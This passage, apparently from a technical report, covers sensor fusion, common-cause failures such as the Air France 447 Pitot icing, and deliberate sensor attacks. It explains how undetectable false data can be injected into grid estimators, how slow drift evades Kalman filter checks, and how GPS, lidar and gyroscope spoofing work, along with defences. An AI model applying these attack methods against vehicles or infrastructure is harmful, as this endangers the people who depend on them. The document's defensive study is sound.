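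*State Estimation* (2026) criticises the method as pessimistic because it cannot benefit from any independent information in the estimates. The pessimism comes from allowing for every possible correlation. *State Estimation* attributes it to treating all data as totally correlated, which is not quite right, because that assumption gave a variance of zero in the example above. The pessimism can't be avoided without more information. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) cites a 2015 proof that no other unbiased linear rule gives a smaller guaranteed bound for two estimates of the full state, and extends the proof to estimates that each cover only part of the state.

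### Using what is known about the correlation

Engineers often know that part of each error is independent. Split covariance intersection, also by Julier and Uhlmann, uses this by enlarging only the part whose correlation is unknown. For a single quantity, let A₁ and B₁ be the variances of those parts and A₂ and B₂ the variances of the independent parts. The bound is

1/P = ω / (A₁ + ω·A₂) + (1 − ω) / (B₁ + (1 − ω)·B₂)

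Suppose an engineer can show that the correlation between the two variance-1 estimates is at most 0.8. Each estimate's error then splits into a part whose correlation is unknown, with variance 0.8, and an independent part, with variance 0.2. With ω = 0.5, the bound on the fused variance is 0.9, which equals the real variance when the correlation is 0.8.

Cros and colleagues extend the method to errors whose correlation is known but not zero, such as the lag that two tracking filters share when their target moves unexpectedly. They prove that their version gives the smallest possible guaranteed bound for two estimates, and it improves on both older methods in their two-dimensional example. However, *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2025) finds that knowing that estimates share one identical noise does not make the best bound any smaller.

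*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) argues that measuring the correlation is better still. An engineer with an accurate reference can record both sensors' errors and compare them. If the true correlation is 0.8, a hundred independent pairs of readings are enough to estimate it to within about 0.07. But this measurement describes ordinary noise, and two sensors whose ordinary errors are unrelated may still fail at the same time.

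### The case for redundancy

Covariance intersection doesn't help with breakdowns, because a failed sensor's error is far larger than its stated variance. Designers rely on redundancy instead. Dalrymple and colleagues give the usual calculation. If two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². They suggest that this could apply to a car that detects objects separately with lidar, vision and radar, or to several AI models that screen the same input for malicious content.

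The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. Reliability engineers often account for shared causes with the beta-factor model. According to ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, the model attributes a share β of each unit's failure rate to common causes, such as vibration, temperature, contamination, miscalibration or poor maintenance, and the rest to causes that affect only that unit. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* adds the assumption that a common cause makes every unit in the group fail at once.

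Take units that each fail once in 10,000 hours. The table gives the probability that all of them fail in the same hour.

| Units | Independent failures | 1% of failures shared | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 5 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 5 in a million |

With β at 5%, two units are about 500 times more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent, and adding a third identical unit makes practically no difference. β has to be below about 1 in 10,000 for the probability that both units fail to be within a factor of two of the independent figure.

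The model is crude because a real common cause may disable only two of three units, or disable them hours apart. Finding a value for β is a larger problem. Nuclear engineers have worked on this longest, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline to a 1975 reactor safety study. Yet in a study on the US nuclear regulator's website, researchers describe the data as extremely sparse, and they had to test their estimation methods on simulated failures.

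### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes airspeed sensors with redundancy at nearly every stage. An airliner calculates its airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, which it measures with forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes. The A330 had three, each with its own heating controller and computer.

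The flight control computers normally used the median of the three speeds. If one speed differed too much from the other two, they rejected it and averaged the rest. This works well if one probe fails, but if two probes ice up together and show similar low speeds, the same rule rejects the correct speed.

All three probes had the same weakness. At high altitude, air can contain more ice crystals than the probes' heating can melt, and the crystals collect inside the tube. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two. On flight 447 the three measured speeds first dropped within about four seconds of one another. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without protection against stalling, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The pilots raised the nose, the aircraft climbed and stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half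 minutes after the first drop in measured speed.

The aircraft also had a stall warning based on a different kind of sensor, vanes that measure the angle of the airflow, and these had not iced up. But the angle at which the warning sounded depended on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, which the computers calculated from the iced-up Pitot probes. BEA concludes that the falsely low speeds probably raised this threshold to about 10° and silenced the warning in the first seconds.

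The inertial sensors, which measure motion without using air pressure, gave independent evidence. In BEA's example, icing reduces the indicated airspeed from 272 to 97 knots. The aircraft's speed over the ground hasn't changed, so its computers calculate that a 30-knot headwind has become a 249-knot tailwind. A filter with the wind in its state would treat such a change as practically impossible. It could have attributed the change to faulty probe readings and estimated the airspeed from the ground speed and the last plausible wind until the ice cleared.

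The loss of airspeed readings did not by itself cause the crash. BEA's simulation suggests that without pilot input, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but kept nearly the same altitude and pitch. The investigators also list inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall among the causes.

The common cause was already known. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that Airbus and Air France had begun replacing the probes but had not yet reached this aircraft, and that Europe's aviation regulator had decided not to make the change mandatory. Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* reports that a Paris appeals court convicted both companies in May 2026. They had denied the charges and won an acquittal in 2023, and further appeals are likely. Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of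 manslaughter in 2009 crash* reports that the court criticised Airbus for underestimating the seriousness of the sensor problem.

### What unlike sensors still share

The usual remedy is to combine sensors that work on different physical principles, since ice in a tube does not affect a gyroscope. This removes many common causes of error, but others, such as weather, remain. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times in clear air and once in 100 times in fog, fog is present 1% of the time, and the misses are independent within each condition. Overall, each sensor misses about 2 obstacles in 10,000, so multiplying the rates gives 4 in 100 million. Both sensors actually miss about 1 obstacle in a million, which is 25 times higher, and nearly all of those misses happen in fog.

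A shared clock can cause the same error in every sensor on a vehicle. If the clock that stamps the camera, lidar and radar data is 50 milliseconds ahead of the one that stamps the vehicle's position, then at 30 m/s the software places every stationary object 1.5 m too far along the road, whichever of the three sensors detected it. A misplaced wall in a shared map likewise causes the same error for a camera and a lidar. A change of reference that shifts a whole satellite constellation, or an attacker who targets several sensors, also produces matching errors. AI models that screen the same input may make related errors because their training data is similar.

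If engineers know the shared cause, such as fog or a clock offset, they can add it to the state, as they can with a misplaced wall, and let the filter estimate it. They can also report the failure rate separately for each condition. In the fog example, both sensors miss 1 obstacle in 10,000 when there is fog, which might justify slowing down or stopping. An average rate of 1 in a million would hide this.

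To check whether sensors' errors are independent, engineers can list the parts, software, data and surroundings that the sensors share, disturb each one, and record which sensors go wrong together. For example, they can put all the sensors in the same fog chamber, shift the clock, move a wall on the map, or cut a shared power supply. These tests cover only the causes on the list. Evidence about other causes has to come from operating experience in which one sensor failed and the others kept working.

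The experience needed depends on the claim. If a unit fails 60 times and none of the failures is shared, β is below 5% with 95% confidence. At one failure per 10,000 hours, observing 60 failures takes about 600,000 hours, and the result supports a joint failure rate below about 5 in a million per hour. Directly supporting the figure of 1 in 100 million per hour would take 300 million hours without a joint failure, in conditions where fog and ice are as common as in real use.

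## Sensor models under deliberate attack

Fog and ice can make several sensors fail together, but an attacker can choose when the error occurs and how large it is.

A noise model assigns probabilities to accidental errors. In the earlier example of a lidar with random faults, two unexpected readings that matched usually meant that the prediction was wrong. Two such lidars with independent faults return the same wrong distance at the same moment, to within 20 cm, only about once in 75 million readings. But an attacker who can alter both readings can make them match at any time, so that figure no longer applies.

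More testing doesn't supply the missing probability, because an attacker studies the design and looks for cases the testers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that, for AI systems in general, an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Engineers therefore usually calculate the worst case, the largest error an attacker with stated abilities could cause without setting off an alarm.

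### Shifts that leave the residuals unchanged

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, answered that question for linear estimators. A grid's control centre estimates the state x, such as the voltage angles at the grid's junctions, from meter readings z. In the linear approximation they studied,

z = H·x + e

where the matrix H maps states to readings and e is the meters' noise. The weighted least-squares estimate is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW·z, where W weights each meter by the inverse of its variance. To find bad data, the software computes the residuals, z − H·x̂, which are the differences between the readings and the values that the estimate implies. It raises an alarm if their overall size exceeds a threshold.

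Suppose an attacker adds H·c to the readings, where c is any error the attacker wants in the state. Putting z + H·c into the formula gives an estimate of x̂ + c. The new residuals are

z + H·c − H·(x̂ + c) = z − H·x̂

which are exactly the old ones. If the original readings passed the test, the altered ones pass too, however large c is, and no other test on the residuals can do better.

The simplest case is two range finders aimed at the same wall. Both measure the distance directly, so H is a column of two ones. If they read 10.1 m and 9.9 m, the estimate is 10.0 m and the residuals are +0.1 m and −0.1 m. If an attacker adds 5 m to both readings, the estimate rises to 15.0 m but the residuals do not change. If the attacker can alter only the first reading, adding 5 m makes the two differ by 5.2 m. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2 m per sensor, that is 18 standard deviations of the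 difference, so the test detects the attack.

An attacker must therefore control every reading that c would change. In a power grid, these can be a small share of all readings, because each meter depends on only a few nearby state variables. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually put a chosen error into one state variable by altering 10 meters. They note that a real attacker would also have to know H, which grid operators don't normally publish, and gain access to the meters or their data. They analyzed the linear approximation and left the full nonlinear equations to later work.

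A Kalman filter is harder to fool because it also uses a prediction, which the attacker doesn't control directly. For the filter with a gain of 0.1 from the earlier sections, a sudden 5 m shift is 24 standard deviations, and any gate would reject it. But the filter follows a slow drift, so an attacker who shifts the measurements by 1 cm per second can add the same 5 m in a little over eight minutes. The average innovation over those eight minutes would be 3.4 standard deviations from zero. At half the speed, the drift takes twice as long, and the average over that time would be only 2.4 standard deviations from zero. An attacker who moves the estimate slowly enough can therefore shift it any distance without failing the innovation tests.

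### Satellite navigation

Satellite signals are so weak when they reach an aircraft that a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). A spoofer who imitates every satellite in view can make all the ranges fit one false position. Receivers look for errors by checking the ranges against one another, so they detect nothing wrong, and the protection level they compute can stay small while the position is kilometres off.

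GPS spoofing may have misled an airliner's navigation system on 2 December 2025. BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air* relays preliminary information from the Romanian authorities about the aircraft's approach to Bacău. It reported GPS faults several times, but its navigation system still showed "HIGH ACCURACY" when the aircraft was about 4 nautical miles (7 km) to the right of the localizer, the radio beam that marks the runway's centre line. The terrain warning sounded as the crew tried to rejoin the beam. They climbed to about 11,000 feet, asked controllers for directions and landed. Deșteptarea, a Romanian newspaper, reports that the airline's own inquiry attributed the incident to spoofing. The official investigation has not yet determined the cause.

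The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes false "PULL UP" alerts during cruise, descent and landing, some of which led crews to climb steeply without coordinating with controllers. The terrain alert also takes priority over the alert for nearby traffic. Crews get no cockpit alert that distinguishes jamming from spoofing, and the position can remain misleading after the aircraft has left the affected area.

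Airliners carry inertial sensors and radio receivers that could expose a false position, but the software doesn't always use them for that. *Effects of Manipulated GNSS* (2025), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, explains that some navigation systems give satellite data priority, so they may adopt a false position even while the inertial and radio positions are correct. Hitomi's designers did the opposite, trusting the gyroscope over the star tracker, so a fixed order of trust can fail whether it favors the inertial sensor or the external reference. The predictive terrain warning has no such cross-check, since it receives the raw satellite position. *Mitigation of Consequences of Failures in GPS / GNSS* (2026), from the Aviation Administration of Kazakhstan, warns that spoofing can also prevent a terrain warning that should sound. Frequent false alarms add to the danger. In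 Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026), IFALPA's president, Ron Hay, told CNN he feared pilots would lose trust in the warnings. One pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes switch the terrain alarms off.

Estimates of how often interference happens vary with the counting method. The airline association IATA uses data recorded by aircraft, which depend least on whether crews file reports. It estimates 59 GPS loss events per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022, according to The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025). Crew reports are much less complete. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) cites an Aviation Week article that reports both EASA's count of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, and an estimate that the real number is 50 times higher.

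Other totals are hard to reconcile. Hunt cites a tracking service that finds about 900 affected flights a day. TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* reports a count by the region's governments of about 1,000 a day over the Baltic alone in early 2025, so the two probably define an affected flight differently. IATA's director general said that spoofing incidents rose by 500% between 2023 and 2024, according to Nigerian NewsDirect (2025). A year later, Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* reported that IATA put the increase from 2023 to 2025 at 193%. Both can be right only if spoofing halved in 2025, which doesn't fit EASA's description of continued growth.

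EASA (2026) also publishes a ranking of affected airspace, which listed 43 regions for the week to 25 November 2026. The agency infers jamming when many aircraft in one area broadcast good position quality and then poor quality. This method detects spoofing poorly, because a receiver that accepts a consistent false position can keep reporting good quality. EASA therefore also looks for jumps in position that would require a physically impossible speed, but a spoofer who shifts the position gradually would not cause such jumps.

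Backup sensors can fail too. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A350 registered F-HMIX operated by French Bee* describes a flight in August 2026 whose crew encountered jamming over the Red Sea. During the descent to La Réunion, they also found errors in the measured distances to ground-based radio beacons, and they landed visually. The investigation is still open, and the notice doesn't link the two problems.

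Losing the signal still matters, though it is usually less dangerous than receiving a false one because the crew notices. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, reports on a flight in New Mexico on 14 May 2026 in which four people died. The military was jamming GPS in the area, and pilots had been warned. Experts told him that the crew should have been able to land with ground-based aids or by sight. The NTSB won't name a cause until its final report, expected in 2027.

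### Lidar

A lidar can register light from another source as an echo of its own pulse. Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, used a laser to add false points to the output of a common 16-beam lidar. In tests on Baidu's Apollo driving software, optimised patterns of such points made it detect a vehicle that wasn't there about 75% of the time. In a simulated drive, the car braked hard for the false obstacle.

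*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun et al., 2020) explains why so few points were enough. A car that is far away or half hidden returns only a few points, so detectors learn to accept sparse patterns. But a car that is close and in plain view should return many points and block the beams behind it. The detectors ignored this, and the attack worked about 80% of the time. Adding a check on whether beams had passed through the supposed car cut the success rate to 5.5%. That check is a simple use of a forward sensor model, like the beam model in the second section, because it compares the data with the readings a real car would cause.

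An attacker can also hide a real object. In *You Can't See Me* (2023), Cao and colleagues made a lidar return false echoes that the driving software discarded as invalid before detection, and the genuine echoes were lost with them. In tests with a moving vehicle, they removed 90% of the target's points in 92.7% of attempts. A lidar model that gives missing echoes a 2% probability would assign a very low probability to a hundred adjacent gaps, but only if the filter scores the gaps. Many systems instead treat a missing echo as no information or as open road.

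These experiments used equipment that researchers had aimed and tuned, and most of the effects on driving were observed in simulators. They show that the attacks are physically possible, but not that anyone has used one on a public road.

### Sound and inertial sensors

The cheap gyroscopes and accelerometers in phones and drones contain a tiny mass on springs, and sound at the right pitch can make that mass vibrate. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son and colleagues (2015) tested 15 models of gyroscope and found that seven responded to sound. They then attached a speaker to a drone with one of those seven, and the drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials.

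Noise alone can cause a crash, but an attacker may also be able to choose the false reading. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models and could bias the output of 75% of them and control the output of 65%. In one demonstration, a fitness tracker counted steps while it lay still. The weakness was often in the electronics after the moving mass, which should have removed fast vibrations before sampling but let some through. Sampling then made these vibrations look like slow, plausible motion.

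Three gyroscopes of the same model respond to the same sound, so carrying spares doesn't protect against this attack, just as it didn't protect flight 447 against ice. Airliners use a different technology, usually laser gyroscopes, so these experiments don't apply to them.

### Authenticating the signal

Cryptography can prove that a message came from the right sender. Galileo, the European satellite system, has offered this protection since July 2025 through a service called OSNMA. Each satellite sends its orbit and clock data with a short code computed from that data and a secret key, then reveals the key about 30 seconds later. The receiver uses the key to recompute the code and checks that it matches the one it received. A forger learns the key at the same time as everyone else, which is too late to use it, provided that the receiver's clock is right to within about half a minute.

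OSNMA's codes protect the content of Galileo's navigation message, but the receiver computes its position from the message's arrival time. An attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them a microsecond late adds 300 m to every range, and the codes remain valid. OSNMA also does little for airliners at present because, according to RNT Foundation's *European Aviation Action Plan for GNSS Interference* (2026), GPS is the only constellation authorised for commercial passenger aircraft.

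### Checking where and when signals arrive

Genuine satellite signals come from all over the sky, while a single spoofer sends all its imitations from one place. An antenna with several elements can detect this difference. If two elements are half a wavelength apart, a signal arriving at an angle θ to the line between them has a phase difference of 180° × cos θ between the elements. That is 0° for a satellite at right angles to the line and 156° for one at 30°. If the phase difference is the same for every satellite's signal, the signals almost certainly share a source.

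This defence assumes that the attacker has only one transmitter, or a few. It is also years away for airliners. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) reports that a standards group has only just begun to evaluate such antennas. The plan states that interference is expected to continue for the foreseeable future and that there is no quick technical fix for all aircraft types.

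Inertial sensors don't use radio signals that a spoofer could imitate, so they offer an independent check. But an airliner's inertial system may drift by up to about 2 nautical miles an hour, or roughly 1 m/s. A spoofer who pulls the satellite position sideways more slowly than that stays within the error the crew would expect, and the aircraft could be 600 m off course after ten minutes. The check also requires an inertial position that the software hasn't already corrected with the false signal. EASA lists deviations in combined inertial and satellite positions among the symptoms of spoofing.

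A sensor that sends out its own signal, such as a lidar or radar, can make that signal unpredictable. In *PyCRA*, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) made the sensor go silent at random moments. Anything it receives during a silence must come from somebody else. If the sensor skips one pulse in 100, an attacker who transmits continuously has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection over 500 pulses. The method assumes that the attacker can't notice the silence and stop in time. Shin and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker with faster electronics than the sensor's can notice and stop in time.

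Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses. Sato and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured nine lidar models and found that this makes it much harder for an attacker to create a false object of a chosen shape. They also found a way to hide real objects that worked on the newer models. It scatters the echoes at random, so the attacker doesn't need to predict the timing.

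A control system can apply the same idea to sensors that emit no signal by adding small random changes to its own commands and checking that the readings change as expected. This detects an attacker who replays old readings, but an attacker who can observe the commands can fake the expected response.

### When at most k sensors are compromised

Another approach assumes that an attacker controls some of the sensors and limits the damage by assuming a maximum number of them. Suppose five sensors measure one distance, honest sensors are never wrong by more than 0.5 m, and an attacker controls at most two. The software takes the median. At least three of the five readings are at or above the median, so at least one of those is honest. Likewise, at least one honest reading is at or below it. The median therefore lies between two honest readings and is wrong by at most 0.5 m, whatever the attacker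 does. The average has no such limit, because a single false reading of a million metres would move it by about 200 km.

Ignoring noise, the state can be recovered from n sensors, any k of which may be compromised, if and only if every set of n − 2k sensors is enough to determine it. If some set were not enough, two different states, A and B, would give the same readings on that set. The attacker could control half of the other 2k sensors while the world was in state A and make them read as in B, or control the other half while it was in state B and make them read as in A. The readings would be identical in both cases, so no algorithm could tell A from B. If the condition holds, the true state matches at least the n − k uncompromised readings, and no other state can match that many, because the two states would then agree on at least n − 2k sensors. *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical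 Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2014) proves the corresponding result for states that change over time.

When every sensor directly measures the same single quantity, the condition is n ≥ 2k + 1. A satellite receiver has four unknowns, so it needs at least 2k + 4 satellites, and ten satellites allow for three false ones. The attacks on ten meters of the test grid mean that no method could guarantee a correct estimate with five compromised meters, even with 1,117 uncompromised ones. Detecting an attack without correcting for it takes less redundancy, because it only requires that any n − k sensors be enough to determine the state.

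Finding the uncompromised sensors can take a lot of computation. With 20 sensors, of which five may be compromised, there are 15,504 possible groups of five, and the number grows very quickly for larger systems. The bigger weakness is k, the assumed number of compromised sensors, because one attack can affect many sensors. A spoofer who imitates one satellite can usually imitate all of them from the same antenna, and a sound that affects one gyroscope affects every gyroscope of the same model. In practice, k counts the kinds of signal an attacker can forge, and a vehicle may use only three or four kinds in total.

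### Sensors that come with proofs

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that critical devices should carry a mathematical proof that they meet a formal specification. Their proposals include provably compliant sensors that reveal tampering. Such a sensor could hold a secret key inside a sealed case, sign every reading with it, and, like the security modules banks already use, erase the key if anyone opened the case.

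Such sensors would stop an attacker who alters readings on their way to the control centre or opens a meter to change its output, which covers much of what Liu and colleagues had in mind. They would not stop any of the attacks on aircraft, lidars or gyroscopes described above, because in each of them the device works as designed. The antenna does receive a radio wave, the lidar's detector does receive a flash of light, and the mass in the accelerometer does move, so the sensor signs an accurate record of a misleading signal. A proof that covers only the device establishes that the reading matches what reached the sensor, but not whether that signal came from a satellite or a truck.

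A specification could also cover the outside world, for instance by requiring a lidar to reject any light that isn't its own echo. The designer could then prove an upper bound on the probability that the lidar accepts a forged pulse, assuming the attacker can't predict its random timing or respond to it fast enough. These assumptions need separate justification, and better equipment can make them false after the sensor is in use.

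## Why cameras have no simple likelihood

A camera records light, and it is hard to infer a state such as "a person 20 m ahead" from that light. A camera's likelihood needs a model of how much light each pixel receives in a given state, and a model of how the pixel's value varies for a given amount of light. Engineers can measure the variation in pixel values on a test bench, but the light each pixel receives depends on geometry, materials, clothing, lighting and weather.

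### Noise in a pixel

The photon transfer method described earlier measures pixel noise. The current EMVA camera standard (EMVA, 2021) assumes that each pixel's noise is independent of the noise in every other pixel and in the next image. Under this assumption, a pair of images from a one-megapixel sensor provides a million independent repeats of the same measurement, which determines the noise variance to about 0.14%.

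These assumptions apply to raw data. The standard excludes cameras that fill in missing colours, remove noise or sharpen edges before they output an image, because this processing correlates the errors of neighbouring pixels. Very low light needs a more detailed model. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) adds an error that every pixel in a row shares and models the electronic noise with a distribution whose tails can be heavier than a Gaussian's. The model in an earlier version, *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020), matched the noise of real cameras better than a Gaussian model did. Its parameters also come from bench tests.

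### Summing over scenes

Let z be the image, x the state, and s the scene, meaning everything that shapes the image. The likelihood is then

p(z|x) = ∫ p(z|s) · p(s|x) ds

The factor p(z|s) describes the pixel noise around the image that scene s would produce. The factor p(s|x) is the scene prior, restricted to scenes in which x is true. If x is "a person 20 m ahead", the integral covers every compatible combination of build, posture, clothing, background, lighting and weather, each weighted by how common it is.

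*Object Perception as Bayesian Inference* (Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille, 2004) describes the same calculation for human vision. It divides the scene into properties that matter for the task, such as an object's shape, and confounding ones, such as lighting and viewpoint, then sums over the confounding ones. The beam model for a range finder is a small sum of this kind, over four possible causes of a single reading.

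For a camera, nobody can directly compute the sum over all possible scenes. Suppose 20 numbers could describe a scene, each with ten possible values. A real street needs far more numbers, but even this gives 10²⁰ scenes, and a computer rendering a million per second would need about three million years to render them all. Drawing scenes at random doesn't help much, because only one in 10²⁰ would have all 20 numbers right.

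A table of precomputed likelihoods is not practical for a camera either. For a range finder with a 30 m range and 1 cm steps, a table of every reading against every distance has 9 million entries. There are 256^1,000,000 possible one-megapixel images with 256 grey levels, a number with 2.4 million digits.

The result also depends heavily on the scene prior. Suppose a person in dark clothing at night looks like empty road in half of all images, and a person in light clothing does in one image in 1,000. If 1% of pedestrians wear dark clothing, the probability that the road looks empty when someone is there is 0.6%. If 20% do, it is 10%. The camera is the same in both cases, but in the second, an image of an empty road is 17 times weaker as evidence that nobody is there.

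### One pixel, two explanations

A matte surface reflects a share of the incoming light, and that share is its reflectance. A pixel value of 50 fits equally well with a reflectance of 0.5 under a light of 100 and a reflectance of 0.25 under a light of 200. Both explanations give the same expected value, and therefore the same photon noise, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1. If the scene prior makes the second explanation four times as probable as the first, its posterior probability is 80%. More photographs or a noiseless camera would leave it at 80%.

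The ambiguity matters on roads, where a bright patch could be white paint or a reflection of the light source (*The frame-level leakage trap*, 2026). Neighbouring pixels often help, because light usually changes gradually across a surface while paint has sharp edges. But this regularity is part of the scene prior, and it fails at the edge of a hard shadow, where the light changes abruptly.

About half of the people who viewed a photograph of a dress that circulated widely in 2015 saw the dress as blue and black, and the other half saw it as white and gold. *Discontinuous Prior-Mode Sections and the Geometry of Ambiguity in Intrinsic Image Decomposition* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each group assumes a different colour of light, and that both combinations of dress colour and light colour produce the same pixels. Software that returns only the most probable combination will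 switch abruptly from one to the other when the image's colours change slightly.

Chen and colleagues also tested a neural network that estimates reflectance, using 1,998 computer-generated indoor images. They shifted the colour of the light slightly and recorded how much the estimates changed. Estimates that changed more tended to have larger errors, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for sensitivity to brightness and saturation. The corresponding correlations for brightness and saturation were 0.09 and 0.02. This fits the idea that the network has learned a prior about lighting and is least reliable where its estimates depend most on that prior. But the correlation is only moderate, and strongly coloured surfaces might be both harder to estimate and more sensitive to a colour shift.

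### Small errors in a million pixels

Suppose software has found the true scene. It could render the scene and compare the result with the photograph pixel by pixel, using the measured noise distribution as the likelihood. With Gaussian noise, a rendering error of r standard deviations in one pixel lowers the log-likelihood by r²/2 on average. An error of 0.1 standard deviations lowers it by 0.005, which is negligible, but the same error in each of a million pixels lowers it by 5,000, which divides the likelihood by about 10²¹⁷¹.

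In the earlier camera example, a pixel that collected 10,000 electrons had 1% noise, so the rendering would have to be accurate to a tenth of that, or 0.1% of the pixel's brightness, to avoid this penalty. Nobody knows the reflectance of a coat or the brightness of a cloudy sky that precisely.

A false scene can then have a higher likelihood than the true one. If its lighting and textures happen to bring its rendering within 0.09 standard deviations per pixel, while the true scene's rendering is off by 0.1, the false scene's log-likelihood is higher by 950 on average. Its likelihood is then about 10⁴¹² times as high, which no reasonable prior could outweigh. As with any misspecified model, the posterior concentrates on the closest match, even if that match is false, and adding pixels only makes it more concentrated.

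Researchers who compare renderings with photographs have often met this problem. *The Wreath Process* (2015) reports that most ways of measuring the distance between two images give "very sharp distributions", in which almost exact matches score highly and nearly everything else scores close to zero. *Learning Inference Models for Computer Vision* (2017) says that the likelihood should describe the imperfections of the rendering model. A likelihood that ignores both these imperfections and pixel noise gives probability only to an exact match.

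Increasing the assumed noise helps, but no single value is right, because pixels share errors just as the 100 beams aimed at a misplaced wall did. If the software has the light too bright by 5% on all 10,000 pixels of a coat, it would have to assume an error of 500% per pixel to get the right uncertainty for the coat's average brightness. The coat's folds and outline would then carry almost no information. *Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs* (Mansinghka, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that interprets images by rendering them and infers the noise level as another unknown.

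Kersten and colleagues illustrate the difference between noise and lighting with photographs of two faces. If random noise is the only disturbance, comparing pixels is a good way to tell the faces apart. If the direction of the light changes, two pictures of the same face can differ more than pictures of two different faces.

### What camera calibration leaves unchecked

Measuring a camera's noise in a laboratory, even to a fraction of a percent, reveals little about the likelihood function a car needs. Pixel noise is a small part of the uncertainty about a street, except in very low light. Most of the uncertainty is in the scene prior, which no bench test can measure. Measuring it would require surveying clothing, road surfaces, lighting and weather wherever the car might drive, and repeating the survey as these conditions changed.

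Developers usually learn the scene prior from images instead. These come from particular places and times, so the prior has the same weakness as the classifier's base rate in the first section. It is harder to correct, because a base rate is one number, while a scene prior covers everything that can appear in a picture. The images also don't record reflectance and lighting separately, so the training data contain the ambiguity that the prior is supposed to resolve.

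The scene models that engineers write by hand for simulators are also difficult to check. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) defines the perception gap as the difference between the simulated and real observation models, or sensor models. Simulated and real pixels rarely match exactly, so researchers use other measures of similarity. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) examined images from neural radiance fields, which learn a 3D scene from photographs and render it from new positions. The two measures that best tracked how much a perception model's results changed were LPIPS and FID, both of which compare images using trained neural networks.

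Other researchers run perception software on matched real and synthetic images. *Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) does this with a detector for rocks on the Moon, and *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) does it with three fixed driving networks. In tests of this kind, a good result applies only to the software tested.

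### Categories without a physical definition

Computing the integral also requires a rule for which scenes count as containing a pedestrian. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. This definition depends on the person's role, so a cyclist who gets off and pushes her bicycle becomes a pedestrian, although her body and clothes reflect light as before. A mannequin on a handcart may reflect light much as a person does, but it isn't a person. Optics predicts the light from a given surface, but it doesn't determine whether the surface belongs to a pedestrian.

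Defining the category by its parts doesn't solve the problem. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that a rule identifying a pedestrian by legs, a torso, arms and a head would also need a definition of each part in terms of pixels. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that rules can specify a pedestrian only partially.

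*CAMUS* (2019) proposes defining objects with a simulator, so that a pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws when its settings include one. This makes questions about a network precise enough to verify mathematically. But the answers apply only to the simulator's pedestrians, and people check whether those resemble real ones by looking at them.

A state made of positions, sizes and speeds avoids the problem of definition, but the camera's likelihood still depends on the scene prior, so it remains hard to compute.

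Physical quantities also help when a category misleads. Jha and colleagues describe a car on a motorway following a van with a bicycle painted on its rear doors. As the car gets closer, the detector begins to report a bicycle. The paint reflects much the same light as a real bicycle would, so a single image may hardly distinguish the two. But the object has been the size of a van in every earlier frame, and bicycles are generally not allowed on motorways. Jha and colleagues propose that a world model should predict a van, treat the new label as a surprise and use such knowledge to resolve it.

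### Adversarial images

A classifier avoids the integral by learning a direct rule from pixels to labels. An adversarial image is one altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Jha and colleagues cite research that found single patterns that cause errors when added to almost any image, and small stickers that make software misread traffic signs. They also cite a study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial images.

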